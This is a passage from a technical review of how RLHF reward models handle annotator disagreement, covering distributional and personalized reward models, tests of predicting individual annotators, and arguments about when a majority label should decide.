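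This cautious ranking protects people who would strongly object to the joke, but it also lets a small group block a response that most people prefer. That group may not exist, because random mistakes can widen the spread just as value differences do. We can't tell from a predicted spread whether people's values differ, so a cautious assistant might avoid a good response because tired annotators made mistakes.

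### Detecting divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues use several labels per pair, which record ties and the strength of each preference. Their model also predicts an average and a variance for each response, then converts the difference between two responses' scores into an expected share for each label. A difference of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the expected and actual shares.

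They also drop the assumption that a person's scores for two responses are independent. Two versions of the same offensive joke would amuse some people and offend others, so each version's scores vary widely between people, even though almost everyone scores the two versions alike. During training, the model therefore treats the two scores as correlated, with a stronger correlation when more annotators call the pair a tie.

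Zhang and colleagues used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well models detect pairs that sharply divide annotators. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a sharply divided pair as more divisive than one that isn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
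| Bradley-Terry, merged labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' average and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier of 1-to-5 ratings | | | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model's AUROC for detecting divided pairs is about 0.16 higher than Bradley-Terry's on each dataset, with no loss of accuracy on MultiPref. However, part of the gain on MultiPref comes from a baseline that is worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.458. Reversing Bradley-Terry's signal, so that large score gaps indicate division, would raise this to 0.542, about 0.07 below the distributional model's 0.615. The 0.615 also has a margin of error of about 0.07, because the test set has 74 sharply divided pairs.

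A developer could use such a model to set aside divisive pairs during training, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but they didn't train an assistant this way. With an AUROC of 0.615, the model would often misjudge which pairs are divisive. Because each annotator judged a pair only once, it also can't separate noise from stable differences between annotators.

### Predicting how many people prefer each response

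A model can also predict the split directly. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language models that judge responses to state the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response B. If a pair has several labels, the judge learns to write the observed share. If it has only one, reinforcement learning gives the judge a reward of

1 − (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the annotator chose B and 0 otherwise. Suppose 70% of people choose B. The judge earns 0.79 on average by stating 70% and only 0.70 by stating 100%, so it learns to report the split even though each pair has a single label.

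Because the judge compares responses in pairs instead of scoring each one separately, it can also output all three percentages in the earlier 60/40 example, which no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce.

With a budget of 50,000 labels, one label on each of 50,000 pairs worked better than ten labels on each of 5,000. With the language model Gemma-2-9B, the mean squared error was 0.076 with single labels and 0.097 with ten. The untrained judge's best result was 0.107. Rescaling its raw probabilities with one fitted number reduced the error to 0.084, which achieved most of the improvement without retraining. With Qwen-2.5-7B, another base model, retraining helped more. The error was 0.089 with retraining and 0.117 with rescaling.

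An error of 0.076 means that the judge typically missed the share by about 28 percentage points. Some of this is sampling error, because each target share came from only ten votes, but removing the most that sampling could contribute still leaves a typical miss of 23 points. The votes came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google language model that judged each pair under a randomly chosen persona. The experiment shows that a judge can partly learn another model's distribution of votes, which may differ from that of any human population.

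Padmakumar and colleagues also use simulated votes, to add information about disagreement to datasets with one human label per pair. They had Llama-3 70B judge each pair ten times and computed a margin m, which is 1 if the ten votes are unanimous, 0.4 if they split seven to three, and 0 if they split evenly. The training penalty becomes

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m)

so the model learns larger score gaps where the simulated voters agree. For 106 test pairs with more than one correct answer, the correlation between its predictions and people's estimates of how ten others would vote rose from 0.57 to 0.63. The gain is small, and the test relies on three people's guesses about what others would choose. The margin also ignores which response the simulated voters prefer. If all ten contradict the human label, m is still 1, and the model learns to favor the human's choice more strongly.

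### Separate predictions for people and groups

Annotator-specific models began in text classification. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 method by Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran in which one network processes the text for all annotators and predicts each annotator's label separately. The method needs annotator identities and enough labels from each person, and it can't predict labels for annotators who join later. Jury learning, introduced by Gordon and colleagues the same year, also models each annotator but adds traits such as gender, race, education and politics. It selects jurors from chosen groups and combines their predicted votes, so the developer has to decide who is on the jury.

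Belay and colleagues group annotators who often agree, which takes fewer resources than modeling each person. In tests on 40 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages, they report better results than from majority voting or from modeling each person. But they scored every method's final predictions against majority-vote labels, so the results show that grouping predicts the consensus more accurately, but not whether it preserves minority views.

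MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed alongside their impossibility result, applies the same idea to assistants. It groups annotators by their comparisons, learns a reward model for each group, and trains one assistant to maximize the score of the worst-off group. This worked in their simulated movie-review experiment, where one kind of review suited both groups. When no one kind of response suits every group, the assistant still has to compromise.

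In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) instead keep a separate reward model for each group. They simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical responses, and collected 971 comparisons. Separating the groups raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

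These results are weak evidence that averaging harms minorities. The pooled model was less accurate than a coin flip, so almost any working model would have improved on it. The paper calls one group the majority and the other two minorities, but each group had 20 raters. Sorting the raters was also easier than it would be with real people, because the groups preferred responses of different lengths and the algorithm received the length of each rater's preferred responses as an input.

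### Learning a new person's preferences

Variational preference learning can adapt to a person who was not in the training data. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, pass a few of a person's comparisons through an encoder. The encoder outputs a probability distribution q over a list of numbers z that represents the person's tastes. The reward model then scores responses using both the text and z. Training maximizes

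E[log p(y | A, B, z)] − KL(q(z | earlier comparisons) ‖ p(z))

The expected log probability is higher when z helps predict the person's label y on a new pair. The KL term keeps q close to p(z), the distribution assumed before the person makes any choices, so that the model doesn't infer too much from a few of them.

Poddar and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. In the first test, one user always chose the more helpful response and a second always chose the more honest one. With GPT-2 as the base model, the method correctly predicted 74.8% of choices, compared with 49.8% for Bradley-Terry. With four users, it predicted 61.5%, compared with 53.5% for Bradley-Terry.

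The Bradley-Terry model was almost certain to do poorly on this test, because the researchers removed pairs on which all users agreed. If two equally common types of user always give opposite answers, a model that doesn't know which type is answering can't predict more than half of the answers correctly. The experiment shows that the encoder can tell such users apart, but not how much this would help on a typical mix of pairs, where people often agree. The method also assumes that a person's earlier answers contain no mistakes.

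Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use a simpler model of a person. Everyone shares the same features of a response, φ(x, y), and person h has a weight for each:

r_h(x, y) = φ(x, y) · w_h

Suppose the features are warmth and length, and response A has a warmth of 2 and a length of 3, while response B has 1 for both. Someone with weights of 1 and 0 cares only about warmth, scores A at 2 and B at 1, and chooses A 73% of the time. Someone with weights of 1 and −1 also dislikes length, scores A at −1 and B at 0, and chooses B 73% of the time.

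Training learns the features and the annotators' weights together by minimizing the Bradley-Terry penalty. For a new person, the features stay fixed and only the weights need fitting, which takes few comparisons. With ten comparisons from each of 500 new simulated users, the model correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model did not improve it, probably because its features were learned without information about who was choosing. The reward-feature model scored 61.6% on a close copy of Poddar and colleagues' four-user test, practically the same as their 61.5%.

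These users were easier to learn than real people. Each liked or disliked 13 measurable features, such as length or the number of adverbs, and never made a mistake. In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues used published reward models in place of users. They kept only pairs with at least three dissenters, and their method matched or beat the ordinary model in most cases. But each of those reward models had learned from many people's merged preferences.

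They also prove that collecting more labels from the same raters has limited value. The main part of the uncertainty about how well a model will do across the population depends on

(V_within / n + V_between) / m

where m is the number of raters and n is the number of labels from each. V_within is how much the model's error varies from one label to another by the same person, and V_between is how much the average error varies between people. If these are 0.16 and 0.04, then 100 raters with 100 labels each give a standard error of 0.020, and 10,000 raters with one label each give 0.0045. However, a single label reveals almost nothing about that rater's own weights, so learning individual preferences still takes several labels from each person.

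*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on this design. It learns a small set of shared reward functions, represents each annotator as a weighted mixture of them, and uses the resulting personal reward models as members of a jury. The weights can't be negative and have to add up to 1, so a mixture can't represent someone who dislikes what one shared function rewards unless another function rewards the opposite.

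Two evaluations suggest that reward models are still poor at judging personalized responses. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares responses of equal general quality that differ only in how well they suit a particular user, and finds that leading reward models do poorly. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), small reward models trained on human ratings of personalized responses reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. This result shows how hard the task is with labels from real people, though it doesn't test the adaptive designs, because the models predicted what raters in general would think.

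### Training assistants on divided ratings

Most of these experiments stop at the reward model, but in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained assistants on real ratings. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five responses to gender-related prompts on toxicity and four other qualities. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses. On average across the five qualities, raters gave different ratings on a five-point scale to 85% of responses.

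The researchers made five versions of the toxicity data and used each to fine-tune seven language models with DPO. They then measured the change in toxicity compared with the models before fine-tuning:

| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

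Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging, which like majority voting merges the ratings into one label per response, worked almost as well as keeping them all. The benefit may therefore come mostly from using everyone's rating to set the label rather than from showing the model that people disagreed.

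The amount of data could also explain part of the result. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 ratings, while requiring unanimity leaves only about 260 responses. Ali and colleagues equalized the amount of data when they compared demographic groups, but they don't describe doing so here. Comparing each smaller set with a random sample of the full data of the same size would separate the two explanations.

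In the demographic comparison, the choice of raters affected toxicity less than the handling of their disagreements did. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, while the difference between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote was 0.084. GPT-4o-mini scored toxicity in both experiments and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Its scores measure how toxic the assistants were by one model's standard, not whether they better served the people who disagreed with the majority.

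### What data these designs need

Designs that predict how people split can use anonymous labels, but serving individuals requires more:

| Design | Training data | What a new user has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning | Anonymous comparisons | Nothing |
| Zhang and colleagues' spread model | Several labels per pair, with strength of preference | Nothing |
| Calibrated judge | One label on many pairs, or several labels on fewer | Nothing |
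| Separate output per annotator | Identities and many labels per annotator | Not applicable to new users |
| Jury learning | Identities, labels and personal traits | Nothing, but someone has to choose the jury |
| Variational preference learning | Several labels linked to each annotator | About 2 to 8 comparisons |
| Reward features | Several labels linked to each annotator | About 10 to 30 comparisons |

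Many public datasets lack annotator identities, even though a random number for each annotator would be enough to link their choices. Without these numbers, a developer may know that 60% of annotators chose the shorter response to one prompt and 60% chose the shorter response to another, but not how many chose it both times. That group could be anywhere from 20% to 60% of the pool. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) examines whether a method can infer individual reward functions without annotator identities. Such a method would have to rely on assumptions about how people's preferences on different prompts are related, because anonymous single labels don't show which choices came from the same person.

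Even when a dataset identifies its annotators, many of them contribute too few labels. In GoEmotions, a dataset of emotions in text that Belay and colleagues use, the number of labels per annotator ranges from 3 to 4,800. Ali and colleagues' participants rated only five responses each. If someone likes short answers but follows that taste in only 70% of her choices, nine relevant comparisons identify it correctly about 90% of the time. If she follows it in 90% of her choices, five comparisons identify it 99% of the time. Tests on simulated users who never make mistakes therefore underestimate how many labels these methods need from real people, who also have more than one taste to learn.

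Most users did not annotate the training data, so they have to answer questions before the assistant can adapt to them. Their answers only help if the model has learned the relevant features. If all the annotators had similar views on religion, the model would be unlikely to learn a feature for it, and might still be unable to represent the views of a user who differed from them after that user had answered 30 questions.

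A personal reward model also has to affect what the assistant writes. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), which builds personal reward models from specialized components, lists several ways to do this, including a separate assistant for each user. A way that needs less compute is to have one assistant write several responses and let the user's reward model choose one. Barreto and colleagues tried this with up to 40 responses per prompt. Their adapted model chose better responses for simulated users than the ordinary one did, and its advantage grew with the number of responses.

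Choosing among responses only works if one of them suits the user. In the earlier study of values in model responses, 15% of sets of four contained a response that leaned towards traditional values. If every response had the same independent chance of leaning that way, about 80% of sets of 40 would contain at least one, but the assistant would have to write 40 responses to every message.

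## How well one annotator's departures can be predicted

Most of the annotator-specific models in the previous section learned the tastes of simulated users. Predicting real annotators is harder, but it also tests whether their deviations from the consensus are just noise. A model can't predict noise from a person's earlier judgments, so if those judgments help it predict her deviations, some of the deviations come from stable differences between annotators.

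A successful forecast doesn't show that the difference concerns values. An annotator who calls every close pair a tie is easy to predict and may have no unusual opinions. A failed forecast shows even less. An annotator may always reject jokes about religion, but a model given eight of her judgments, none of them about religion, has no basis for predicting that.

### Learning from one person's examples

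For *PersonaJudge*, He and colleagues collected 4,200 judgments from 32 professional annotators. In each of two tasks, helpfulness and harmlessness, 21 annotators judged 100 pairs each, and ten people did both. The annotators chose A, B or neutral while the interface logged their clicks, scrolling and mouse movements. Afterwards they watched a replay of their session and explained their reasoning aloud.

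The researchers kept 60 of each annotator's judgments for testing and drew examples from the other 40. A language model received one, two, four or eight examples and predicted that annotator's judgment on a new pair. It first predicted whether she would have a preference and, if so, which response she would prefer. Each example contained her judgment, either alone or with the interface log, her spoken reasoning, or both. The researchers tested four language models, for a total of 64 settings, and compared the results with those of a base judge without examples.

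| Examples shown to the model | Harmlessness accuracy | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (base judge) | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgments and interface log | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgments and reasoning | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Judgments, log and reasoning | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Spoken reasoning helped most, but recording it took about five minutes per pair, compared with less than a minute for the judgment itself. The largest gain came from showing Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight examples with reasoning, which raised its accuracy by 9.9 points on harmlessness, to 58.1%, and by 5.8 points on helpfulness, to 55.8%. These are among the best results from many settings, so they probably overstate the benefit. After a correction for testing 64 settings, only three differences from the base judge remained significant on harmlessness, and one of those was a drop in accuracy. No differences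 remained significant on helpfulness.

Much of the improvement seems to come from predicting ties. Annotators chose neutral on 44% of harmlessness pairs, but the base judges did so on only 1% to 2%, so they missed nearly all the ties. When an annotator had a preference, the base judges matched it roughly 80% of the time. With examples, the models matched about 36% of the ties but only about 58% of the preferences. These shares are rough because the paper's tables give inconsistent figures for how often the models chose neutral after seeing examples.

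Examples from other people provide a better test of personalization. He and colleagues took a model's prediction from one annotator's examples and scored it against another annotator's label for the same pair. Accuracy was higher when the examples came from the annotator being predicted, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 points on helpfulness. Both differences were statistically significant, which is good evidence that the examples contain information specific to the annotator.

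The paper also says that this advantage grows with the number of examples, as we would expect if the model is learning about the person. On harmlessness, it does grow, from zero with one example to about 4 points with eight. On helpfulness, it is already 4 points with one example and hardly changes with more. Part of the helpfulness advantage may come from the procedure, which ruled out neutral predictions for two annotators who rarely chose neutral.

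Simple rules that ignore the text do about as well. The next table covers pairs with a majority label and averages PersonaJudge's results over all 64 settings.

| Prediction rule | Harmlessness accuracy | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The most common label in the task | 45.1% | 34.3% |
| The annotator's own most common label | 50.2% | 46.4% |
| PersonaJudge | 49.0% | 52.7% |
| The consensus label for the pair | 79.8% | 76.7% |

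The consensus rule has an unfair advantage because the consensus includes the annotator's own vote. Always predicting the annotator's own most common label is the more important baseline, and PersonaJudge did not significantly beat it on either task. But PersonaJudge's average includes settings in which the interface log made predictions worse, so its best settings may well beat this baseline. When the model saw several examples, He and colleagues balanced them between ties and preferences, so the examples did not show how often the annotator called a tie.

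### Accuracy on deviations

He and colleagues treat the pairs on which the annotator deviated from the consensus as the decisive test. On those pairs, PersonaJudge predicted her exact label 36.7% of the time for harmlessness and 36.0% for helpfulness. A model predicting the consensus would score zero there by construction, and they conclude that group-level information can't reach this accuracy.

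Zero is too low a baseline, because guessing uniformly among the three labels scores 33.3%. Picking at random between the two labels that differ from the consensus scores 50%, although it would be wrong every time the annotator agreed with the consensus. Always answering neutral, the most common harmlessness label, uses only group-level information and would match PersonaJudge on harmlessness if 37% of the deviating labels were neutral.

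Two further measures are meant to show that the model's departures from the consensus follow the individual's. The first, alignment lift, is how much more often the model departs from the consensus when the annotator does than when she agrees with it. The lift was 11.7 percentage points on harmlessness and 14.7 on helpfulness. The second is how often the model chose the annotator's label, rather than the one remaining label, when both departed from the consensus. The rate was 61.7% on harmlessness and 63.2% on helpfulness, against 50% for a random choice between the two labels.

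Together with the accuracy on deviations, these figures show how often the model left the consensus:

| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Model left the consensus when the annotator did | 59% | 57% |
| Model left the consensus when the annotator agreed with it | 48% | 42% |

The model departed from the consensus so often that its departures were only weak evidence that the annotator had departed too. On harmlessness, she departed from the consensus in about 24% of the cases where the model did, compared with 20% of all cases. On helpfulness, the figures were 29% and 23%.

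Even this small lift might not come from knowing anything about the individual annotator. Every deviation comes from a pair that split the panel, while many of the agreements come from unanimous pairs, which are probably easier to judge. A model that ignored the annotator but departed from the consensus on 59% of split harmlessness pairs and 36% of unanimous ones would produce the same lift. For helpfulness, the corresponding rates are 57% and 20%. A model might also beat the 50% benchmark for direction without knowing anything about the dissenter, because when the consensus is neutral but A is slightly better, dissenters and models may both lean towards A.

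A more informative test would compare the model's predictions for annotators who disagreed on the same pair. If the signal is personal, the model should deviate from the consensus more often when predicting the dissenter than when predicting the two annotators in the majority. The control that uses other people's examples would also be more informative if it covered only deviations. He et al. report neither comparison, so their evidence for personalization is stronger across all judgments than on deviations.

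### Other tests with real annotators

Personal data helped more in predicting the harm ratings in PluriHarms. Li and colleagues had language models predict one person's ratings of 50 prompts, given either that person's ratings of the other 100 or the group's average ratings. The table gives the average error on the 100-point scale.

| Method | One person's ratings | Group averages |
|---|---|---|
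| GPT-4.1, rated examples | 19.6 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5, rated examples | 19.5 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4.1, written summary of the ratings | 23.3 | 26.0 |

Random guessing had an error of 38.6 points, and GPT-4.1 without any ratings had an error of 26.3. The group averages therefore barely reduced the error, while a person's own ratings reduced it by about a quarter. The written summaries lost much of that benefit, perhaps because a short description of someone's values leaves out information in the individual ratings.

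The results don't show how much the models learned about which prompts each person finds harmful. Someone who rates everything 20 points above average is easy to predict once a model has seen a few of their ratings. Average ratings also lie closer to the middle of the scale than most people's own ratings, so a model that predicts averages will be wrong about people who use the extremes. Li and colleagues' main results don't include a baseline that predicts each person's own mean rating, or one that adjusts the group's rating of a prompt for how severe that person usually is. Everyone rated every prompt, so the data would support both comparisons.

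The Learning With Disagreements shared task, a competition for language researchers, has also begun to test predictions of individual annotators' answers. Its second edition mainly scored how well systems predicted the split of labels on each item (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023, *SemEval-2023 Task 11*). In the third edition, teams could also predict what a particular annotator would answer (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). In one item, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four annotators rated the reply's sarcasm 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, and a system had to predict each rating.

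Two of the four datasets were VariErr and R2, the small sentence-pair datasets described earlier. The other two covered sarcasm, with 872 annotators, and irony, with 506. Fifteen teams took part, and 11 tried to predict individual annotators' answers. Some put an annotator's earlier answers in a language model's prompt, while others trained smaller models on annotator identities or demographic traits.

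The overall winner was Sorensen and Choi's system, described in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025). They trained a language model on more than 40 datasets with disagreement, fine-tuned it for each task, and put as many of the annotator's earlier answers as would fit in its prompt. In one test, removing those answers raised the error from 0.119 to 0.216, even though the model had already trained on that person's labels. This suggests that the examples matter a great deal, but they also show the model how people in general do the task. Replacing them with another annotator's examples, as He and colleagues did, would show how much of the benefit is specific to the annotator.

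The competition's simple baselines were random answers and the most common label in the training data, so its results don't show whether the winner does better than always predicting each annotator's own most common label. Its error measures also average over all annotators, which means a system can score well by predicting the labels people agree on, even if it misses most departures from them.

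Two other studies suggest that training a model on an annotator's labels works better than showing it examples of them. Chen and colleagues tested a small Qwen model on VariErr. It predicted 47.2% of labels correctly when it saw only an annotator's ID number, 53.5% when it saw 50 of her answers, and 63.8% after training on her answers. Part of that gain must come from learning the task. Further training to distinguish the annotators from one another made the model's explanations more recognizable as a particular annotator's, but label accuracy fell to 62.7%. A model can therefore get better at imitating someone's writing without getting better at predicting her choices. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, found that prompts containing an annotator's own examples did not consistently predict individual annotators' labels better than a prompt for the majority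 label.

### Which annotators are hard to predict

In He and colleagues' study, average prediction accuracy for individual annotators ranged from 37.5% to 56.5% on harmlessness and from 38.6% to 65.5% on helpfulness. Annotators who deviated from the consensus more often were harder to predict. With each annotator's own vote left out of the consensus, deviation rate and prediction accuracy correlated at −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness. Adjusting for how often each annotator chose neutral changed the correlations to −0.58 and −0.43, and the second was no longer quite significant.

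The models were also less accurate for annotators who chose neutral more often. The correlation was strong on helpfulness (−0.89) and weak on harmlessness (−0.27). The helpfulness result is partly due to the models predicting neutral on only about 13% of pairs, compared with 31% for the annotators, so they were bound to do badly on people who choose neutral often.

How often an annotator chose neutral is the clearest stable trait in the study. Among the ten people who did both tasks, those who often chose neutral in one tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.73. With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. An annotator's predictability in one task did not carry over to the other. Annotators do differ in their tendency to choose neutral, but this could reflect caution, indifference or a strict idea of what counts as better, so it doesn't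 show that their departures from the consensus come from lasting values.

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) found the same link between dissent and poor prediction in a much broader study, which tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets of binary labels or ratings. Perspectivist models predict individual annotators' labels instead of one correct label. For each annotator, the researchers calculated how often other people rated the same text differently, then tested whether this rate predicted the algorithms' error on that annotator's held-out labels.

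The squared error, divided by the square of the scale's range, rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of disagreement (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a 100-point scale, that adds 250 to the mean squared error. A model that is typically off by 20 points for an average annotator would be off by about 25 for one who disagrees one standard deviation more. The result held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms.

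The share of texts that an annotator had rated made no significant difference. This is surprising, because an algorithm that learns personal views should do better when it has more of a person's labels. Perhaps the algorithms mostly learned what people have in common. But the study is observational, and people who rate many texts may differ in other ways from those who rate few.

### Noisy dissenters or models that favor common views

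Noise alone could make frequent dissenters hard to predict. Suppose everyone has the same preferences, but one annotator reports them correctly 90% of the time and another only 60%. The second annotator departs from the consensus more often, and even a perfect model of the shared preferences would predict only 60% of her labels correctly.

Models that favor common views would produce the same pattern. Suppose two annotators never make mistakes, but one disagrees with most people on 5% of pairs and the other on 30%. A model that has learned only the common view will be right 95% of the time for the first and 70% for the second. Lowmanstone and colleagues lean towards this explanation, concluding that existing algorithms tend to be biased towards people with popular opinions. Their data can't rule out carelessness, because a careless annotator and a consistent dissenter can have the same disagreement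 score.

Simulations of NUTMEG, the method that estimates a separate true label for each group, show that scarce data can make a minority's views hard to predict even if its members are as careful as everyone else, and that careless labels make the problem worse. Ivey and colleagues allowed annotators in either group to give careless labels. NUTMEG recovered the minority's views less accurately than the majority's because it had only a quarter as much data from the minority. Raising the rate of careless labels from zero to 25% lowered accuracy on the minority by a further 4% on average.

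*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, tests more directly whether models favor the majority, but it gives only weak evidence that they do. On disputed posts, about 70% of predictions matched the majority label and 30% matched a minority annotator, even for a model with a separate output for each annotator. But if three annotators split two to one, 67% of the labels already belong to the majority, so a 70% match would show little bias. The study also averaged the separate outputs into one prediction, which can hide a minority view that the model has learned.

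Repeated judgments could separate the two explanations by showing how predictable each person can be. He and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask their annotators to judge the same pairs again after a delay, which would have given a ceiling for accuracy. In the three-day study of ten people described earlier, participants favored the same response in 68% of repeated comparisons. If every choice is equally likely to be a slip, even a perfect model of such people would be right only about 80% of the time.

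The ceiling on accuracy is much lower for deviations, because slips are overrepresented among them. Suppose an annotator choosing between two responses truly disagrees with the consensus on 10% of pairs and slips on 15% of all pairs. She then deviates on 22% of pairs, made up of 8.5% where she reports a true disagreement and 13.5% where she agrees with the consensus but slips. A model that always predicted her settled view would predict only 39% of her deviations. PersonaJudge's 37% is not directly comparable, because its annotators had three labels. Still, a low score on deviations doesn't by itself show that a model predicts someone's views poorly.

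Researchers could decide between the explanations by asking each annotator to rejudge 20 pairs on which she departed from the consensus and 20 other pairs a few weeks later, without seeing her first answers. If frequent dissenters contradict themselves more than other people do, and the models come equally close to the ceiling set by each person's consistency, noise explains the poor accuracy. If dissenters are as consistent as everyone else but the models fall further short of the dissenters' ceiling, the models favor common views. At the speed of He and colleagues' annotators, 40 repeats would take less than 40 minutes per person, compared with about eight hours to record someone's reasoning on 100 pairs.

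## When the consensus should decide

If a frequent dissenter judges her pairs again and gives the same answers, her view is stable, but the developer still has to decide how much weight to give it, which no measure of disagreement can determine. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the weight depends on the annotators' role. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves, provide evidence about some fact, or have their own authority over how the assistant behaves.

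### One refusal, three roles

A user asks how to read the messages on their 15-year-old's locked phone. Response A explains how. Response B refuses because the child has some right to privacy and the phone might belong to someone else. It suggests talking to the child instead. Two of the three annotators choose B, so the consensus label favors the refusal.

If annotators extend the designers' judgment, the correct label is the one the designers would have chosen. Suppose their guidelines tell the assistant not to help anyone get into another person's device. A dissenter who prefers a response that gives such help has made a mistake, however carefully she thought about it. But if the majority rejects a response that the designers prefer, the dissenter who chose it is right, and the designers can overrule the majority. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because Ouyang and colleagues wrote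 that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. They also used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cutoff when choosing annotators, which makes sense if annotators are stand-ins for the researchers.

If annotators supply evidence, the developer has to say what it is evidence of. It could be evidence about whether explanations like A lead to harm, for instance because many people who ask about a child's phone are really spying on a partner. The dissenting label is then a weak reason to think that A is harmless. It could also be evidence about what the community considers acceptable, and then the label is one answer in an opinion poll.

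If annotators have authority, the dissenting label is a vote. The dissenter is outvoted two to one but hasn't made an error, because a vote can settle a dispute that has no correct answer.

| Role of annotators | The dissenting label | Who should annotate | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | A mistake, if the designers prefer B | People who predict the designers well | Usually one label |
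| Evidence about harm | Weak evidence that A is harmless | People who know the subject | Usually one label |
| Evidence about community standards | One answer in a poll | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | The share who chose each response |
| Authority over the assistant | A losing vote | A random, representative panel | Whatever a fair procedure requires, with majority rule as a starting point |

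Annotators can't follow a role that nobody has explained to them. Ouyang and colleagues told theirs to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't say by whose standards. All three annotators in the phone example might agree that the company would refuse and that most parents would want an answer, but they could still split two to one if two answered for the company and one for parents. Coyne suggests such confusion may partly explain the low agreement in preference data. He has no experiment to support this, but a developer could run one by giving the same pairs to annotators with differently worded instructions.

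Coyne recommends splitting the annotation task by type of question. Designers can decide an assistant's tone, since it is their product. Evidence about community standards should settle what counts as offensive, and factual evidence should settle whether a medication dose is correct. He would leave politically controversial questions to a panel with authority, including whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US election. He accepts that there is a correct answer to who won, so the panel would decide only whether the assistant gives it. Someone could fairly object that refusing to state a settled fact is itself a failure of accuracy.

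Splitting the task doesn't remove the need to weigh its parts against each other. The phone example raises separate questions about harm, what parents may do and the company's policy, but the assistant has to give one response. Coyne acknowledges this problem and notes that any method that ends in a single reward already contains such a weighting.

### How much a majority proves

The best argument for letting a majority settle a fact is the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose an odd number of people choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each person independently has the same probability p, above one half, of being right. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that the majority's chance of being right then rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. With p at 0.7, as in earlier examples, that chance rises from 78% for a panel of three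 to 98% for a panel of 25.

These averages include unanimous votes, so they overstate how much a divided vote proves. If both options were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the majority is right depends only on its margin d:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^d)

With p at 0.7, two annotators who agree on B are right 84% of the time. If a third also chooses B, this rises to 93%. If she chooses A, it falls to 70%, the same as for a single annotator. Her label is weak evidence, but it cancels one of the labels for B, and a developer who records only that B won loses that information. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) applies the formula to a panel of 14 that splits eight to six. That majority is right only 84% of the time, the same as two annotators who agree.

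Annotators who share a misconception break the independence condition. Suppose each annotator is right 80% of the time on most prompts, but only 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the misconception applies. Each is still right 70% of the time overall.

| Annotators | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
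| 9 | 90% | 80% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |

Adding annotators beyond nine no longer helps. On the misleading prompts, a panel of 25 is wrong 98% of the time, and the dissenters are right. The majority also tends to be wrong when a question is too hard for most people. If only 40% of annotators would notice the faulty method in the earlier number theory example, the majority of a three-person panel would notice it 35% of the time, and the majority of a 25-person panel only 15%. More votes make the result worse in such cases, so the developer should ask a mathematician.

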